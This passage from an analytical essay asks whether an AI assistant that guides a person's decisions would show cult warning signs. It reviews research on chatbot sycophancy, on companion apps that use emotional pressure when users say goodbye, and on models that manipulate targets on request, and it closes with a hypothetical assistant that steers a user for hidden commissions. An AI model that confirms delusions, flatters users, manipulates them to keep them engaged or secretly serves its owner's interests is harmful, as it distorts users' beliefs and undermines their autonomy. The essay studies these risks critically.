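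The sample is the greater limitation. The 19 participants came through the Human Line Project, whose members felt chatbots had harmed them, and through contacts in the media. The study included nobody who had similar conversations without becoming deluded, so it cannot show how common such episodes are or what protects other users. Over half the participants had mostly used GPT-4o or GPT-5, older OpenAI models, and the researchers did not know which models the others had used.

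### Better comparisons, smaller changes

Unlike the studies of Unification Church workshops, the experiments had a comparison group chosen at random, so Hackenburg and colleagues can attribute the extra 21 pence to the conversation with the AI. They also include the people whom the chatbot failed to persuade, unlike surveys of former members. But the 19 people in the message analysis are a selected group, like Singer's informants.

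However, the experiments include almost none of the changes that make cult cases serious. Participants talked for between a few minutes and an hour, mostly about subjects the researchers had chosen, while many people spend years in a high-control group. None of the experiments recorded whether anyone left a job, ended a marriage or gave away their savings. Choices of that size appear only in case histories such as Torres's. Like Amy's path to the hijacking, his story cannot show what he would have done otherwise.

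The political effect faded over several months, as Schein's model predicts when nothing in a person's surroundings supports a new belief. An AI guide that someone consults every day might provide that support. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to use either an ordinary chatbot or a less agreeable one for a year, and recording their decisions about work, money and relationships. Mehta and colleagues rightly consider it unethical to provoke delusions for an experiment, but this study would not need to do that, since many people already use ordinary chatbots.

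## Would an AI system that guides most of a person's decisions show the warning signs?

No study has yet followed people who let one AI system guide most of their decisions for a year or more, so the evidence comes from four-week trials, tests of apps and ratings of single conversations. It suggests that current systems clearly show two of the ten warning signs: users reveal far more to them than they learn in return, and their owners profit from that use. A few other signs appear in a minority of conversations. The two signs that matter most, concealment at entry and increasing difficulty in leaving, are weak so far, but a company could easily strengthen them.

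The broadest evidence is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own chatbot, Claude. The researchers had an AI model rate 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand or did next. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

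Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-step scale, so the percentages are approximate. They also count conversations, not people. The most common severe problem, distorted belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. If these cases were spread evenly, someone who has five conversations a day would have about three in two years, out of 3,650 conversations. More likely, most users have none and a few have many, but the researchers could not check this because they could not link conversations by the same person.

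### Information and other people

Present AI systems do not exercise *control of information* in the strict sense, because they do not stop anyone from reading their critics. They could develop a milder form as people ask one system to summarise their news, email and search results, since selecting true facts can be enough to mislead, as in Chandra and colleagues' model. In the Claude conversations, the chatbot rarely invented things outright, and the usual problem was that it agreed with what the user already suspected. In some severe cases it responded to stories of surveillance with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users seldom checked the stories against anything else.

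The evidence on *isolation* is mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who used it longer each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants at the start.

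The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to a type of topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused the slight fall in average loneliness over the month. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far less than someone who consults an assistant about everything would.

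On average, 23% of ChatGPT's text replies reminded users of the value of human connection and 15% suggested a social activity. A high-control group would be more likely to discourage such contact. Current assistants therefore do not generally cut people off from others, though they may fill a gap that other people would otherwise fill. In about a quarter of the Claude conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, users seemed to have nobody else to turn to.

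### Names, aims and next steps

Someone who opens a chatbot usually knows that it is an AI system and which company sells it, so *concealment at entry* is much weaker than it was for David Molko at the bus stop. But the user usually does not know what instructions the company has given the chatbot. A commercial assistant could hide a preference for certain products, just as Teng and colleagues' chatbot hid which way it was pushing users.

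Present systems mostly lack *commitment by undisclosed steps*, because nobody has planned the steps. Conversations in which Claude's replies distorted a user's beliefs did tend to escalate, for example from a first suspicion to belief in an elaborate conspiracy, but users generally drove the escalation. This makes the sign harder to apply than it is with a recruiter who knows what comes next and can disclose it or lie about it. A chatbot that responds to each message as it arrives may have no plan to disclose, so a user who asks where the conversation is leading cannot get a reliable answer.

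### Secrets, doctrine and labels

*Disclosure of secrets in one direction* is the clearest match. People readily confide in chatbots, which have no secrets of their own. In *Ask ChatGPT*, a review of the risks to individual users, Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) warn that AI systems can retain everything a person shares and that companies may use it for targeted advertising. Unlike NXIVM, which held members' secrets as collateral, the large companies show no sign of threatening to expose users who leave. But users still depend on the company to keep behaving well and to keep their data secure.

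Ordinary assistants don't have a *doctrine no experience can correct*, and they will usually argue against their own advice if asked. But the user may supply the doctrine. Sharma and colleagues describe users who built theories in which every event, even a technical glitch, confirmed that somebody was persecuting them. The chatbot rarely questioned whether this was plausible.

*Language that ends doubt* appears in some conversations about relationships. Users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and it described the partner as "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting". Such a label can stop a user's questioning, as "bourgeois mentality" did for Lifton's students, though here it usually favours the user. The label may be correct, because some partners are abusive. But Claude has only the user's account, and a user who accepts the label has less reason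 to find out the partner's side.

### How hard is it to leave?

Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, pressure users who try to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by sending each 200 goodbyes. In five of them, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none. The goodbyes were scripted and a language model played the user, although the paper's abstract describes them as "real farewells".

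The researchers then asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it replied "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds. They stayed out of curiosity or, when the messages were more forceful, to answer back in anger. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. An extra minute or so is a very small *exit cost*. A further experiment found that the tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that pushes too hard may lose customers.

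Attachment to an AI system could gradually make it harder to leave. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one AI model that were more or less inclined to befriend them. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, those with the friendlier versions felt about 10 points better understood than those with the colder ones, and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended.

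Meanwhile, people at first found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues think people may come to want such a chatbot more while liking it less, as happens in some addictions. They also found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. But sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and someone might feel the same when an evening class ends.

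*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) mentions contrary evidence from a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people. Four weeks after the trial ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than an AI companion. Leaving is therefore easy for most users now, but it could become harder when an assistant also holds someone's records and plans.

### Whose goals change, and who gains?

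Nobody has tested whether users' *goals follow the leader's changes*, which for an AI guide would mean that users change their goals after the company updates the model. One case suggests that they may not. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported something like grief, whereas a member with Zablocki's hyper credulity would have accepted the change. Companies know the date of every update, so Zablocki's test of who changes first would be easier to run on chatbot users than on cult members.

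Some evidence suggests that users can follow a chatbot's advice without adopting new values. Sharma and colleagues found a small number of conversations in which people had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". These users had handed over a decision, but they still judged the result by their own standards. The researchers found nobody who had clearly adopted values that were not their own, although such a change would be hard to detect in a single transcript.

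*Benefit to the influencer* is present in nearly every commercial system. Companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising and purchases, so longer conversations are worth more to them. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, which may explain its polite goodbyes, but one app is too little evidence to be sure.

User ratings give companies another incentive. Users gave Claude a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that trained its model only on such ratings would reward disempowering replies. When the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, it neither strongly favoured these replies nor reliably avoided them.

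### Would a model use a cult's methods if asked?

An assistant that behaves well by default might still manipulate people on its owner's instructions. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier. One model played a persuader with a task such as selling a retirement plan with inflated returns, and another played the target. Most models did not consistently refuse the 472 unethical tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted.

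The researchers looked for 15 tactics and scored each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). One was "exploitative cult tactics", which they defined as overwhelming affection followed by isolation, manipulated information, loss of sleep and emotional manipulation. The models used these tactics less than almost any other on the list, and relied most on false information and appeals to emotion. This is only mildly reassuring, because the conversations lasted at most 15 turns, too short to isolate anyone or deprive them of sleep, and the list counted social isolation and creating dependency as separate tactics.

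Models became more manipulative when they were given the target's weaknesses, even if the goal was harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. But the instructions listed the tactics and told the persuader to choose among them according to the target's vulnerabilities. The test is therefore good evidence that these models would exploit a weakness on request, but not that they would do so unprompted. A model also played the target, so the test cannot show how well the tactics work on people. Newer models may refuse more often, or may manipulate more skilfully.

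The result matters for an AI guide because, after a year or two, the system would have detailed information about its user's weaknesses. Its owner could exploit them by changing the system's instructions, without sending out trained recruiters.

### How an AI guide differs from a cult leader

A cult leader has plans for his followers, while a chatbot usually starts from what the user asks for. In most of the worrying Claude conversations, users sought the verdict or the script. This difference is important, but it protects only people whose own goals are safe. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites the case of a British man who planned to kill the Queen and was reassured by a chatbot that he was not mad and would succeed. Some users also want to be told what to do. A few called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of this was role-play.

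A chatbot also doesn't place the user in a group, so no cellmates shout at him, nobody denounces him, and he loses no friends by leaving. But other members can protect a person too, as they did when people in the therapy organisation in *Extreme Influence* shared their doubts. Users who get bad advice in separate private conversations may never find out about one another.

The strongest reason to doubt that ordinary use is coercive is that people can stop. Schein's definition of coercive persuasion requires something that keeps the person from leaving, and most people could close the program without losing a home, a job or the hope of salvation.

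In other respects an AI guide could have more influence than a leader. Dr. Vincent's captors had to reconstruct his past through months of interrogation, whereas an assistant may already hold years of voluntary disclosures. It answers at three in the morning, when friends are asleep, and it can filter most of what the user reads. It may also serve an interest that the user cannot see. To promote a product or a political view, its owner can change the advice that millions of people receive on the same day.

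### Two years with one assistant

Suppose Marta, a bookkeeper, moves to a new city and starts using an AI assistant for her work. She knows which company makes it, but not that the company earns a commission on the courses the assistant recommends. In month 3 she describes a quarrel with her sister and asks who was right. The assistant calls the sister toxic, and Marta stops returning her sister's calls. By month 6 she gets her news only from the assistant's summaries. By month 9 she talks to it most evenings and has quit her running club.

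In month 12 Marta mentions that she is bored, and the assistant suggests a free course in interior design. A paid course follows, then a business plan, and in month 16 the assistant drafts her resignation letter. Her business does badly, and the assistant explains each poor month as normal for a new company. In month 20 she tries a rival assistant, but it has no information about her clients or plans, so she goes back to the first one. In month 23 the company updates its model. The new version recommends franchises over independent businesses, and within a week Marta prefers franchises too.

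| Month | Warning sign | Design choice that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concealment at entry; benefit to the influencer | Disclosed aims: the assistant states its owner's commissions before she relies on it |
| 3 | Disclosure of secrets in one direction | She can inspect and delete what it remembers, and the company may not use it to sell to her |
| 3 | Language that ends doubt | It asks how her sister would describe the quarrel and gives reasons instead of a label |
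| 6 | Control of information | Summaries link to the originals and include a source that disagrees |
| 9 | Isolation from alternatives | Referral to other people: it encourages her to go back to the running club |
| 12 | Commitment by undisclosed steps | It sets out the likely costs before the first course, and suggests a human adviser before she resigns |
| 17 | Doctrine no experience can correct | They agree in advance what sales figure would count as failure |
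| 20 | Rising exit costs | Portable records that a rival assistant can read |
| 23 | Goals that follow the leader's changes | The company announces the change and lets her compare the old version's advice |

An observer would have had trouble proving coercion at any point in these two years. Nobody threatened Marta. She might have been lonely in a new city anyway, her sister may really have treated her badly, and many people leave dull jobs for risky businesses. But by month 20 she depended on the assistant far more than she had at the start, and she had given up her job without knowing who profited from the courses that led her to do it.

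Disclosing the system's aims would probably help most, because she would learn them in month 1, when she can ignore the advice without losing anything. This applies Delgado's point about timing to software. In Chandra and colleagues' model, though, knowing about a bias did not fully protect the user.

The other choices are less certain. In Fang and colleagues' trial, heavier users were lonelier even though the text version often recommended human company, so a reminder may not be enough. An owner who earns more when Marta stays also has a financial reason to avoid referrals. Portable records would let her change assistants but would not make her less reliant on having one, and they would give her secrets to a second company. None of these trials tested portable records or the disclosure of aims. Kirk and colleagues varied whether the chatbot could see earlier conversations and found that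 this made no difference to its appeal over four weeks, though two years of memory could matter more.

### What does Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbid?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans, among other practices, AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision he would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, if significant harm results or is likely. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7%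 of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A regulator does not have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. But Marta's case would be difficult. The concealed commission is the most likely to count as a deceptive technique. The label for her sister probably came from the model's general tendency to agree with users, which the company may never have intended. Her resignation is the obvious harmful decision, but it followed dozens of exchanges that look harmless one at a time, and nobody can observe what she would have done without them. It is also unclear whether loneliness is one of the situations the second ban covers.

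The companion apps' goodbyes have the opposite problem. The technique is easy to identify, but an extra minute of conversation is hardly significant harm.

Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent the damage a chatbot could do over months or years, for example by reinforcing a person's low mood. He also argues that telling people they are talking to an AI system does not stop them from becoming attached to it. The British trial supports this, since some participants became attached even though they knew they were talking to AI.

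A regulator might learn more from evidence about many users than from one person's history. Companies often give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups. If users of one version bought far more courses or left their jobs more often, the comparison would show that the version had influenced their decisions, which Marta's own records cannot show. Krook also considers data protection, consumer and medical device law as alternatives. European data protection law already lets people transfer data they have given one company to another, so Marta could take her messages with her, though probably not the conclusions the assistant had drawn about her.
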